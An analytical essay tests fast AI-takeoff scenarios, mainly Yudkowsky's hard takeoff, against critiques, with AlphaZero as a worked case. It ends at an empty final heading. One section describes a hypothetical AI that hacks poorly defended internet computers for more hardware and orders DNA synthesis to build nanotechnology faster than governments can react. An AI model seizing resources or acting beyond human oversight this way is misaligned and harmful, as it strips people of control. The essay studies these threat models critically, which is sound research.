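# The fastest plausible AI takeoff, and which steps in the story already need a superintelligence

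## What a takeoff is, and how to test a story about one

An AI takeoff is the transition from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is about as capable as a skilled human across most cognitive work, to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Researchers have argued for decades about how long a takeoff would last, and their estimates range from minutes to centuries.

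Some of that spread comes from where authors place the start and end of a takeoff. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set AGI at the level of the median human. They define ASI as a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. A takeoff that must reach that level will last longer than one that ends just past the best human. The researchers also expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are, so the takeoff would start from a system with uneven abilities.

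The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 6*, a chapter guide written for an online reading group, he defined a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes to days. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but did not rule out a slow one. CeSIA's AI safety textbook still uses "fast" for days or even hours, but "slow" has gained a newer sense, which is gradual, with no sudden break. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* notes that a takeoff that is slow in this sense can also be over quickly, so it is safer to give a length in days or years than to use either label.

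### Training, running and effective compute

Today's AI models acquire most of their abilities in a training run, a long computation on thousands of chips that adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs improve. For the largest models, a run takes weeks or months. Using the finished model is called inference. On the day a laboratory finishes training an AGI, it can start as many copies as its chips will hold, but making a smarter model usually requires another training run.

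Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, since a better algorithm gets the same result from fewer chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three trends. Computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year, spending on hardware by about 2.5, and algorithmic efficiency by about 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold a year, with wide uncertainty on each factor.

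Effective compute is growing about tenfold a year, or 0.6% a day. Suppose, for illustration, that getting from AGI to ASI took a thousand times more effective compute. The present trend would deliver that in three years. A one-day takeoff would have to happen about 1,100 times faster than the trend, so anyone who proposes one needs to explain where the extra growth would come from.

A common answer is hardware overhang, which means that more computing power is already installed than a newly found algorithm needs. If a new method trains an AGI on a thousandth of a laboratory's chips, the laboratory can try a run a thousand times larger without buying anything. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an essay posted to the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2018, calls this implausible because researchers with a promising system would already be using all the hardware they could get. But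 an overhang can appear even if every chip is in use, when a much more efficient method replaces a wasteful one. The objection does hold for small improvements, because laboratories use each gain as it comes, so a large overhang requires a large, sudden gain in efficiency.

### Bostrom's relation

Bostrom put the speed of a takeoff into one relation. Write $I$ for the system's intelligence, $O$ for optimisation power and $R$ for recalcitrance:

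$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Optimisation power is the effort going into making the system smarter, whether from human engineers or the system itself. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further unit of intelligence takes.

The shape of the growth depends on how $O$ and recalcitrance change. With a steady human team and constant recalcitrance, intelligence grows linearly. Once the system does most of the work on itself, $O$ rises in proportion to $I$, and constant recalcitrance then gives exponential growth. If recalcitrance also falls as the system improves, say in proportion to $1/I$, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to $I^2$ and would become infinite at a finite date, though in practice some limit stops it first. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to $I$, growth is linear again.

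Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point where the system's own work becomes the main source of its improvement. Crossover is harder to reach than it sounds, because a feedback loop can be real but negligible. *Superintelligence 6* works through a case in which Google makes its search engine 10% faster. Google's employees spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours searching, so the company saves 0.05% of its labour, and its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast.

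At crossover, the AI supplies as much effort as the humans do, so $O$ has doubled and, if recalcitrance is unchanged, the work goes only twice as fast. For a takeoff to happen in an afternoon, the AI would have to supply far more effort than the humans, which copying might make possible, or recalcitrance would have to collapse.

The relation is true by definition, so it cannot settle which of these happens. The guide reconstructs Bostrom's argument in ten lines, with the relation at the top, and places the problem in a later step, where a high ratio of $O$ to $R$ before crossover is supposed either to produce explosive growth or to mean that crossover is close. Bostrom expected low recalcitrance near human level because there could still be text the machine had not read, hardware no one had bought for it, and possibly one last missing insight. A commenter on the guide objected that a machine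 would be unlikely to reach human level without already drawing on the first two. The commenter has turned out to be right about text, since Genewein and colleagues describe internet-scale data as close to exhausted. Bostrom's argument therefore depends largely on the missing insight and on who finds it.

### Taking a story apart

A complete takeoff story includes a starting system, a discovery, whoever or whatever makes the discovery, the compute it runs on, the time each step takes, and an end point. The discoverer is the easiest of these to leave out, because a writer can say "then there is a breakthrough" without saying who or what made it.

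The test is to name, for each step, the least capable agent that could carry it out in the time allowed. If humans, chance, or an AI that already exists at that point in the story could bring the step about, it is a path step. If only a system at or near superintelligence could do so, it is a consequence step. Consequence steps may well happen after a takeoff, but they cannot help cause one.

The time allowed for a step matters, because an ordinary research community can find things in ten years that nobody could find in a morning. The particular skill a step needs also matters. A commenter under *Superintelligence 6* suggested that the first good optimiser of algorithms need not be a general intelligence, and could improve its own source code without understanding the outside world. If a story has already produced such a narrow program by means the test allows, then a step that needs only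 superhuman algorithm design is a path step.

The oldest argument in the field shows why the starting point matters. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned that such a machine could design better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion" in a passage that Gizmodo reprints. But his loop begins with a machine that is already superintelligent. He left the building of that first machine to people, who would need to understand more about the human brain or human thought. His argument is therefore about what follows a takeoff. An argument about the takeoff itself has to replace his premise with a weaker and more contestable one,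 that a machine only as good as human AI researchers would also start the loop.

### One day, step by step

In one short takeoff story, an AI finds an algorithm that trains a human-level mind in an hour, and by evening it is superhuman.

Suppose that training a human-level mind would otherwise take three months, or about 2,160 hours, on the same chips. An algorithm that cuts this to an hour is some 2,000 times more efficient than the one it replaces. Genewein and colleagues put the normal rate of algorithmic progress at 3 to 6 times a year, so the whole field would need between four and seven years to find an improvement of that size. The discovery requires a superintelligence only because the story has it happen in a day. A system that can do several years of a field's research in a day is already superintelligent, at least in AI research, so the story assumes the kind of system whose origin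 it is meant to explain.

"By evening it is superhuman" could also happen in two ways. The laboratory might train a larger mind for ten hours instead of one, which takes no genius, only a method whose results keep improving with scale. Or the new mind might redesign itself, in which case a human-level researcher has to do in a few hours what takes human researchers years.

| Step | Least capable agent that could do it in the time | Kind of step |
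|---|---|---|
| An AI finds the algorithm within a day | A system that does years of the field's research in a day | Consequence |
| The laboratory trains a human-level mind in an hour | Its present engineers, on its present chips | Path |
| The laboratory trains a larger mind by evening | The same engineers, if the method scales past human level | Path |
| The human-level mind redesigns itself by evening | A system that does years of research in hours | Consequence, unless speed and copying make up the difference |

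The step in the top row is circular. Only a superhuman system could have found the algorithm in the time the story allows, and if such a system already existed, the takeoff was over before the story began.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* comes close to making this objection. It calls Bostrom's arguments for a fast takeoff "fundamentally circular", since each matters only if one already assumes that some key part of the process is fast. On the content overhang, for example, the essay grants that a finished AI could absorb a library very quickly, but replies that the relevant interval is the time between building one version and building the next, better one. On the speed of science, it argues that research projects do not go from subhuman to superhuman in days, and that Bostrom cannot dismiss that record by appealing to superintelligence, because the question is how superintelligence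 arises in a world that has none.

The essay's logic is sound up to human level. It assumes human levels of cognitive ability until machines match people, the point at which a takeoff starts. After that, the researchers may be software that its owners can copy and speed up, and the essay allows that a human-level mind running much faster than real time might alter the picture "to some degree".

### Three ways out of the circle

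*Foom & Doom 1*, a 2025 essay, describes the classic version of a fast takeoff, in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or maybe months, on very little compute. Every step up to the discovery of the algorithm is within human ability. The search may take twenty years, but the takeoff can still be short because it begins only when the first AGI runs. The story does depend on one discovery producing most of the progress, and the recent record counts against that. Genewein and colleagues attribute the gains in algorithmic efficiency largely to the accumulation of many small changes rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

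In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues more generally that somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first, because a slightly worse version of something is easier to work out than the thing itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of very fast takeoff, answered that essay section by section in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He argued that a precursor with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the ability. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, added little to earlier AI technology and still broke the trend in Go performance. Both claims can be true, because a precursor could exist and still be much less capable than the AGI that follows it.

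The algorithm could also arise by chance during training, in which case this step needs no agent at all. A training run is a search, and its designers don't have to understand what it finds. Yudkowsky cites human evolution as evidence that a small change in design can sometimes yield a great deal of generality. Natural selection adds genes a few at a time, yet humans gained a huge range of abilities over chimpanzees in a short stretch of evolutionary time. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for usefulness, whereas AI developers are, so they will probably pick up generality earlier and in weaker forms. Human evolution does show that a blind process can produce general intelligence, but not how likely a particular training run is to do so. Any takeoff story could include such an accident, so a story that relies on one needs some independent reason to expect it.

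The remaining way to avoid circularity is a series of slightly better systems. In the version that Astral Codex Ten describes, early coding assistants speed up AI research a little, intermediate systems speed it up more, and near-human systems then do the vast majority of the work. Each system only has to help build the next one, so no step requires an ability that earlier steps have not produced. The circularity objection, which applies to single leaps, therefore fails if the steps are small enough.

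A separate question is how capable AI must be before its improvement becomes self-sustaining. The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted in Mind Matters (2018), pointed out that none of the billions of human brains has designed an intelligence within its own lifetime. If so, one human-level AI working alone would not get far. The argument is much weaker for thousands of copies that share their results, since thousands of people sharing results produced today's AI. Machines have also been helping to improve machines for decades. *When Machines Improve Machines* notes that engineers depend on programs whose calculations no human could make, and that this has brought continued growth without an abrupt explosion.

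### How long each rung takes

The length of a takeoff story is the number of rungs on its ladder multiplied by the average time per rung. Christiano observes that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky agrees, but thinks the gap might be only a month, or even an hour. He compares the process to a nuclear pile, where each generation of neutrons is larger or smaller than the last by a fixed factor. Over a thousand generations, a thousand neutrons dwindle to about 370 if the factor is 0.999, but grow to about 2,700 if it is 1.001, and they keep growing. He notes that the first pile, in Chicago, was almost critical an hour before it went critical.

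The nuclear pile analogy is good evidence that a smooth change in design can produce a sharp change in behaviour, but poor evidence about whether a takeoff could happen within hours. How fast a pile's reaction changes depends on how quickly one generation of neutrons follows another. The speed of an AI takeoff likewise depends on its generation time, the time one full cycle of improvement takes. Yudkowsky gets his figure of a month by comparing the last 10,000 years of human progress with the timescale of evolution, which doesn't account for the time needed for training runs or experiments.

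A takeoff story also can't just assume that the systems on the higher rungs will find a way around the delays. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* criticises this habit, and argues that the bottlenecks are structural and do not disappear because model development speeds up. Under the test, a shortcut found on rung eight can shorten rung nine but not rungs one to seven. If each rung takes an hour, ten rungs take ten hours. If each needs a three-month training run, they take two and a half years, unless something found on the way makes the later runs shorter.

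## An AI that rewrites its own code: Yudkowsky's hard takeoff

The best-known story of a very fast takeoff comes from blog posts that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2008, during a public debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky expected that an AI would begin to improve its own program and, within weeks or hours, become far more capable than anything else in the world. He nicknamed this process "FOOM". Yudkowsky and Hanson later collected the debate in a book. Of these posts, *Hard Takeoff* (December 2008) explains the mechanism most fully, and *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) restates the case at greater length.

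In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI learns to understand its own source code and rewrites itself to be better at rewriting. It uses each gain in ability to find the next one, and it takes over or builds more computers. Eventually it develops molecular nanotechnology, which means molecule-sized factories that can build other things, such as much faster processors.

### The first rewrites

According to Yudkowsky, the process could start with a breakthrough by human researchers that lets the AI redesign more of its own algorithms. A population of self-modifying programs, with an automatic scorer to pick the winners, might also happen upon a series of improvements that does not level off. Or somebody rich might run an existing design on an unprecedented amount of computing power. These starts need only human researchers, money or luck, so the start of the story is a path step. Yudkowsky also thinks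 the loop can begin with a machine much less capable than Good's, which is already far beyond every human.

Humans could also make the AI's own first contribution. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky says that the AI must understand the theory of AI well enough to rewrite *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard textbook, and not just be able to edit its own code. He guessed that this ability would appear at about the time the AI approached human level in general, and he expected the real acceleration to begin then. Human researchers wrote the textbook, so a human-level AI could do the same, given enough time.

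A commenter under the post raised the harder problem that an AI might have little code worth rewriting. He expected a working AI's code to be small and already well optimised, with most of the mind in a vast number of learned coefficients. This describes today's models well, so rewriting their training code doesn't produce a better AI until after another training run.

In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell (2023) describes each cycle of self-improvement as designing a better architecture or learning algorithm and then training again. A commenter replied that full training runs would be rare, because the AI researchers would mostly adjust existing models with short bouts of extra training and combine them as components, so each cycle would be quick. Cannell answered that large runs remain important as long as they are the only way these models gain new long-term knowledge. On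 either view, the first rewrite is a step on the path to superintelligence, but it might take days or months to produce a better AI.

### Returns on reinvested thinking

Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to spending the interest from a bond on more bonds. With $m$ as the rate of return, this gives the same exponential growth as Bostrom's relation does when recalcitrance is constant and the system does most of the work on itself:

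$$\frac{dy}{dt} = my, \qquad y = e^{mt}.$$

In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky goes further. He argues that once an AI's output is used to improve the AI itself, growth should either die out quickly, because improvements stop yielding further improvements, or keep accelerating. Steady growth at a pace people could follow would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought unlikely.

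This argument is about the shape of the curve. As another commenter pointed out, $m$ can take any value, so nobody can predict speed from the equation without estimating $m$. Output doubles in 35 years if it grows 2% a year and in 35 hours if it grows 2% an hour, but the curve has the same shape in both cases.

Yudkowsky's figures for the Chicago nuclear pile support this. Each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times as large as the last, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the prompt neutrons, which emerge immediately, had reached the same factor on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times faster for the same return per generation. Training runs and experiments could slow AI research in the same way that the late neutrons slowed the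 pile. Yudkowsky allows for a version of this, in which the AI spends time waiting for slow sensors and machinery.

He expects the AI to avoid slow investments where it can. An improvement of 0.1% an hour, if the AI can keep repeating it, compounds to about 6,300-fold in a year, far more than a single project that yields 100-fold in the same time. An AI would therefore rewrite software before it built a chip factory. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but it assumes a long supply of improvements that each produce gains within an hour. *Why AI may not foom* gives a simple case in which the supply runs out. A program that is 25% efficient can double its efficiency only twice before it reaches 100%.

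Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes the broadest attack on this step. His targets are the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, but his objections apply equally to Yudkowsky. One objection is that good ideas get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept up Moore's law, the doubling of transistor counts about every two years, by spending far more on research. Thorstad expects the productivity of AI research to fall too, whoever does it, because the difficulty lies in the problem itself.

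The chip industry's record can also support the other side, since growth continued for four decades despite the eighteenfold fall. The outcome depends on whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty. The chip industry increased its effort by hiring people. In Yudkowsky's story, the AI that comes out of one round of research does the next round, so effort could rise much faster, but we can't tell from Moore's law whether it would rise fast enough.

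Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is more troublesome for a takeoff in hours. Suppose a cycle of AI improvement takes three months, and the AI makes nine-tenths of it instantaneous while the remaining tenth stays as slow as before. The cycle still takes about nine days, which is only ten times faster. To go any faster, the AI would have to shorten the remaining tenth as well.

Thorstad also argues that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding. This objection is weaker, partly because the result depends on the scale. In chess ratings, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Yudkowsky had also already argued in his 2008 post that Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, got poor returns from extra computing because it searched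 through positions by brute force, while human players, who learn the regularities of the game, seem to improve in proportion to their hours of study. The returns therefore depend on the algorithm, which the AI is supposed to be improving.

Thorstad concludes that advocates of explosive growth have not met their burden of proof, which is a weaker claim than saying such growth is impossible. I think he is clearly right about anyone who is confident that a takeoff would take only hours.

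Hanson objected in the 2008 debate that innovation comes as many small pieces from many sources, so no single project should pull far ahead. Yudkowsky describes a view he attributes roughly to Hanson, in which one AI among seven billion people adds only a little to progress in computer science, even once it reaches human level, and growth speeds up gradually as AI labour gets cheaper. Hanson still predicted growth far faster than today's, with the world economy doubling somewhere between every month and every year.

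Yudkowsky replies that groups pool their thinking badly. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by vote with advice from strong young players. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into anything. The game shows that one superior mind can beat a crowd. But at the start of a takeoff the AI is only as good as a member of the crowd, so the example applies to a later stage.

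His other reply works from the start. Most people are not scientists, and most scientists don't work on AI, so the AI has to outdo a fairly small research field, not all of humanity. Enough copies of a human-level researcher might do that, so this is a path step. Hanson's view of innovation has held up well on one point, since Genewein and colleagues also attribute most algorithmic progress to many small changes. But his forecasts relied on brain uploading, and machine learning has advanced much faster. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* therefore treats Christiano as the gradualists' main advocate since then, and reports that even he gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

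### More hardware, seized or built

In one case in *Hard Takeoff*, an AI running on a thousand processors calculates that the improvements it already has in mind will take another fifty years. So it studies the code of operating systems and routers, finds weaknesses, and takes over poorly defended computers on the internet. Yudkowsky notes that this may not take genius, and that the AI might rent the machines instead. People already hack and rent computers, so an AI could acquire existing hardware before it is superintelligent.

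Yudkowsky guesses that 10,000 times the computing power might make the AI's self-improvement only ten times faster, so the fifty-year list would take five years. He gets from five years to weeks by arguing that each later improvement is worth more because it runs on 10,000 times as much hardware, and that this might tip the AI into runaway growth. Whether it would depends on the same unknown returns as before.

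A 10,000-fold jump also requires an AI that starts small. Cannell expects the first AGI to need one of the world's largest supercomputers for its training, and notes that even his home machine is not quite 10,000 times smaller than the largest. An AI that starts on a supercomputer can't make that jump because there aren't 10,000 more like it.

He also estimates how quickly an AI could retrain itself if it controlled every high-end AI chip in the world. In 2023 he put the number of these chips at under a million, with a combined output of about $10^{26}$ operations a day. He estimates that training a human-level AI takes between $10^{24}$ and $10^{26}$ operations, and assumes that each further level takes ten times as many as the one before. At the upper estimate, training the first level above human takes more than a week. At the lower one, he allows perhaps three levels in a week, although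 by his own figures the third alone would take about ten days. He adds that an AI could probably rent only a tenth of the chips, and that training spread across the internet might be 10 to 100 times less effective.

These figures are now dated, as Cannell expected. If the stock of chips had grown at the rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate for AI hardware, about 3.75-fold a year, it would be about fifty times larger after three years, and a ten-day run would take about five hours. The hardware limit therefore loosens every year, provided a human-level AI still needs as much computing as Cannell estimated.

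Cannell puts the lead time for new chips at months or years. Human industry cannot design, manufacture and install a new generation of processors in days. Doing so would take a superintelligence, so this is a consequence step.

### Molecular nanotechnology

In the 2013 version, the AI turns to nanotechnology after it has used up the quick improvements. By then it can predict how proteins fold. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some within 72 hours, and uses the proteins to build improved ribosomes, the structures that assemble proteins in living cells. It uses these ribosomes to develop molecular factories, and then faster processors.

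No human research community has built such factories, so designing them within days is a consequence step. How much this weakens the story depends on when the step comes. If the AI is already superintelligent, it develops nanotechnology after the takeoff, and the takeoff would be just as fast without it. But Yudkowsky also writes that superintelligence would probably follow from this point "if not already present". That version is circular, because an AI short of superintelligence has to invent molecular manufacturing to get the computing power that makes it superintelligent.

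Even a brilliant designer would have to wait for each order to arrive, and at 72 hours an order, ten rounds of trial and error take a month. Yudkowsky answers worries about slow experiments by asking the reader to imagine a high-speed civilisation in a box with slow internet access, working out the quickest way to get better tools. Such a civilisation might well need very few experiments, but it is also a superintelligence by any usual definition, so assuming one can't help explain how a superintelligence arises.

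One part of the step has turned out to be easier than it was in the story. DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised program with no general intelligence, now predicts protein structures far better than people can. Yudkowsky had suggested that nanotechnology was liable to follow very soon after a solution to that problem, but it has not. He was imagining a general AI that had the solution, so this doesn't refute him. It shows that structure prediction was a path step and that most of the difficulty comes after it. Cannell doubts that the rest is possible at all, because he regards living cells as nanomachines that are already close to the best practical design.

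### What the chimpanzee comparison shows

Yudkowsky's main evidence that large jumps are possible is the human species. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same gross anatomy, yet humans have landed on the Moon. Natural selection produced the difference through random mutation, without foresight, and it works very slowly. By Yudkowsky's figures, a mutation that raises fitness by 3% has only a 6% chance of spreading through a population, and needs about 875 generations (some 22,000 years) to do so in a population of half a million. Engineers can foresee problems and change many parts of a design at once, so he expects them to need less effort than evolution did.

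He also argues that brains did not become much harder to improve as they got better. About 3.2 million years separate the early hominid *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million *Homo erectus* from modern humans. If each advance had been ten times harder than the last, the second interval should have been far longer. Yudkowsky admits that the fossil markers are arbitrary and that selection for intelligence probably intensified, which would hide some of the rising difficulty. But he points out that if each new mutation had brought only a tiny benefit, few would have spread.

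This is decent evidence about size. It counts against the idea that greater intelligence always demands exponentially more hardware, and it shows no sign of a barrier just below human level. It is weak evidence about speed, because even the fastest stretch of human evolution took many thousands of years. In 2008 Yudkowsky called it only a light suggestion of a threshold, since the two lineages separated long enough ago for many successive adaptations to accumulate. The record also stops at human level, which is where a takeoff begins. Thorstad similarly criticizes Chalmers for drawing a general rule from the single case of Alan Turing's success in designing computers.

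Cannell explains the gap differently. He thinks that human brains are ordinary primate brains, somewhat enlarged, and that language made the difference by letting people accumulate knowledge across generations. A species can cross that threshold only once, and an AI trained on human writing starts beyond it. Yudkowsky had considered this argument in 2013 and replied that humans may be only 1% of the way over the threshold, since they cannot copy skills directly from one mind to another. He also raised the objection that the first 1% may have brought most of the benefit. AI systems can copy skills to one another without superintelligence, so any benefit from doing so is available from the first day of a takeoff.

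### How much room there is above the brain

Cannell's central objection is that brains are already near the limits of efficient design, which leaves little room for a jump of many orders of magnitude in days. Yudkowsky has written that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the laws of thermodynamics allow. Cannell replies that if the brain performs $10^{14}$ synaptic operations a second on 10 watts, a millionfold improvement in energy efficiency would leave less than one electronvolt for each operation. That is too little for reliable ordinary computing, which loses energy whenever it erases information. Exotic reversible computers might achieve this efficiency, but only with severe drawbacks in size, speed or materials.

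The calculation answers the claim about energy well, but energy doesn't limit an AI. A 100-megawatt data centre draws ten million times as much power as the brain in Cannell's calculation. His case against a sudden jump depends on software. He argues that evolution and human researchers have searched widely and arrived at the same solution, neural networks. If so, an undiscovered design thousands of times better is unlikely. One commenter asked why the same reasoning wouldn't have ruled out the human lead over other animals, whose brains are presumably efficient too. Cannell's explanation from language answers this, but language then has to account for nearly all of that lead. He also says he has found room for perhaps a few orders of magnitude of improvement himself, but he thinks developers will need much of it just to reach AGI.

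Another commenter on the essay proposed a middle course, in which software improves by 10 to 1,000 times over 6 to 12 months and progress then waits for new hardware. The commenter contrasted this with stories of a 10,000-fold gain in the first few days. Humans and AI would work together on the first few generations, each of which would take a few months and bring less than a doubling. These numbers are hard to reconcile, because a hundredfold gain takes nearly seven doublings. If the early generations use up half a year, the later ones must arrive every few weeks or bring much larger gains. Still, human-level researchers could take every step, and the pace is not absurd. At the threefold yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency that Genewein and colleagues report, a hundredfold gain takes about four years, so the commenter's scenario requires progress four to eight times faster.

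### Whether the case needs hours

Yudkowsky has never tied his argument firmly to the shortest timescale. In a comment under the 2008 post, he claimed that the AI would miss the narrow range of speeds that feel natural to humans, and would be either too slow to matter or too fast to follow. In 2013 he wrote that the stretch between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence "might be months or years, or days or seconds". He also left the timescale open in his 2021 exchange with Christiano, and his 2025 book with Nate Soares puts the jump inside a single training run.

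He included seconds because a processor performs billions of sequential operations each second, while a neuron needs at least a millisecond to recover between signals. But a training run needs far more operations than a computer can perform in a second.

For practical purposes, Yudkowsky compares the AI's speed with how fast others could respond, and he estimates that governments and large bureaucracies take weeks or months to react. Most governments would be too late to respond to a two-month takeoff, even though it would be hundreds of times slower than one that lasted an afternoon.

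## A real system that passed human level within hours: AlphaZero

A program has already gone from random play to well above the best humans in less than a day, though only at board games. In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go in three days. Two months later it announced AlphaZero, a more general version that also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Neither program studied any human games.

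### Self-play with tree search

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before training, the numbers inside it are random, so it plays randomly. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the following training loop.

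1. Before each move, the program explores 1,600 imagined lines of play, which takes about 0.4 seconds. At each position $s$ in a line, it picks the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average estimate of the positions that the move has led to so far, $P$ is the network's probability for the move, $N$ counts how many times the search has tried it, and $c$ sets how much the program explores. The search therefore starts with the moves the network rates most probable and turns to others if those lead to positions with low estimates.

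2. The program chooses a move according to how often the search tried each one. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.

3. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c'\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term compares the network's estimate $v$ with the actual result $z$. The second compares its move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ with the search's preferences $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. The last term keeps the network's internal numbers $\theta$ small.

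4. The improved network guides the next round of searches, which makes them stronger, and the loop repeats.

The loop works because searching usually finds better moves than the network picks on its own, so the network always has a stronger player to copy. In the final version of AlphaGo Zero, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 alone and 5,185 with search. The loop makes AlphaGo Zero better at Go but never changes the learning procedure, so this is not self-improvement of the kind Yudkowsky described.

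### How long the training took

AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, after 36 hours of training. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. DeepMind also trained a larger network for 40 days, and it won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the first figures for AlphaZero in 2017, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. The same group published a fuller evaluation in *Science* in 2018, as *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*.

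| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier champion program | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Lee |
| Time to pass it (2017) | 4 hours | Under 2 hours | 8 hours |
| Time to pass it (2018) | 4 hours | 2 hours | 30 hours |
| Whole training run (2017) | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Whole training run (2018) | 9 hours | 12 hours | 13 days |
| Games of self-play (2017) | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
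| Final match (2018) | 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws against Stockfish | 91.2% of games won against Elmo | 61% of games won against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

The earlier champion programs could already beat the best humans, so AlphaZero passed human level sooner than the table shows.

The training was fast partly because DeepMind generated the games on 5,000 TPUs, Google's own processors for neural networks. Four hours on 5,000 TPUs is 20,000 chip-hours, so a machine with four TPUs, like the one AlphaZero used in its matches, would have needed about seven months to generate the same games. The Go training run in the 2018 version had the same number of steps as the one in the earlier version but took about nine times as long. DeepMind trained the network on 16 chips in the 2018 version and 64 in the earlier one, which may account for part of the difference.

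Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly throughout training. Three hours in, it captured stones greedily, like a human beginner. By 19 hours it had learned the fundamentals of territory and of keeping groups of stones alive, and by 36 hours it had passed AlphaGo Lee. Gradual progress can therefore cross the whole human range in a day or two if each round of the loop is short enough.

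Thorstad points out that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess. Yudkowsky replies that the gains from more computing power depend on the algorithm, and AlphaZero's results support him. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 60 million, and it still won when it had a tenth of Stockfish's time. In the 2017 tests, its rating also rose faster than Stockfish's as both programs got more time.

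### The years of research behind it

Developing AlphaZero's algorithm took far longer than training the system. Its search builds on Monte Carlo tree search, which researchers introduced for Go in 2006, and its network design came from image recognition. Earlier programs, such as NeuroGo and RLGO, had also learned Go from self-play, but they reached only a weak amateur level.

DeepMind's first AlphaGo, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, began by learning to predict the moves of human experts. It had separate networks for choosing moves and for judging positions. For AlphaGo Zero, Silver and colleagues merged the two networks and adopted a newer design from image recognition. They tested these changes separately and found that each added about 600 Elo points, or odds of roughly 30 to 1 in a game.

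AlphaZero needed four hours to pass Stockfish, but it appeared 26 months after the match with Fan Hui. Those months are more than 4,500 times as long as the four hours, even without counting the earlier decades of research. The reported hours also exclude some preparation, because the researchers tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings with a network from a preliminary run.

AlphaZero therefore shows that once someone has the right algorithm, the last stage, from beginner to superhuman, can take hours. DeepMind's engineers did this with chips Google already had, so such a training run is a path step. Finding the algorithm was also a path step, because human researchers did it over several years. But AlphaZero is not evidence that an AI short of superintelligence could find a comparable algorithm in a day, as the one-day story requires.

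### Exact rules and a free simulator

The researchers gave AlphaZero the exact rules of each game, so its search could compute the position after any sequence of moves. The program therefore had a perfect simulator that needed only computing time. The rules also determined the result, so each game ended with a correct score that no human had to assign.

AlphaZero relied heavily on being able to play many games quickly. Assuming a steady pace, it played about 19 million games of chess in the four hours before it passed Stockfish. A person who plays ten games a day for fifty years plays about 180,000. Because it could play so many games, AlphaZero needed to learn only about a hundredth as much from each one as a person does. If each game had instead been a one-hour real-world experiment, running 19 million of them, 5,000 at a time, would have taken more than five months.

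But exact rules do not guarantee perfect play. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) cites an argument by Zhou and Riis that programs like AlphaZero can become champions without becoming true experts, especially in games where the best play depends on a pattern across the whole position that self-play rarely reveals. Superhuman programs can also have serious weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that beat a leading Go program in over 97% of games by tricking it into blunders.

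### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

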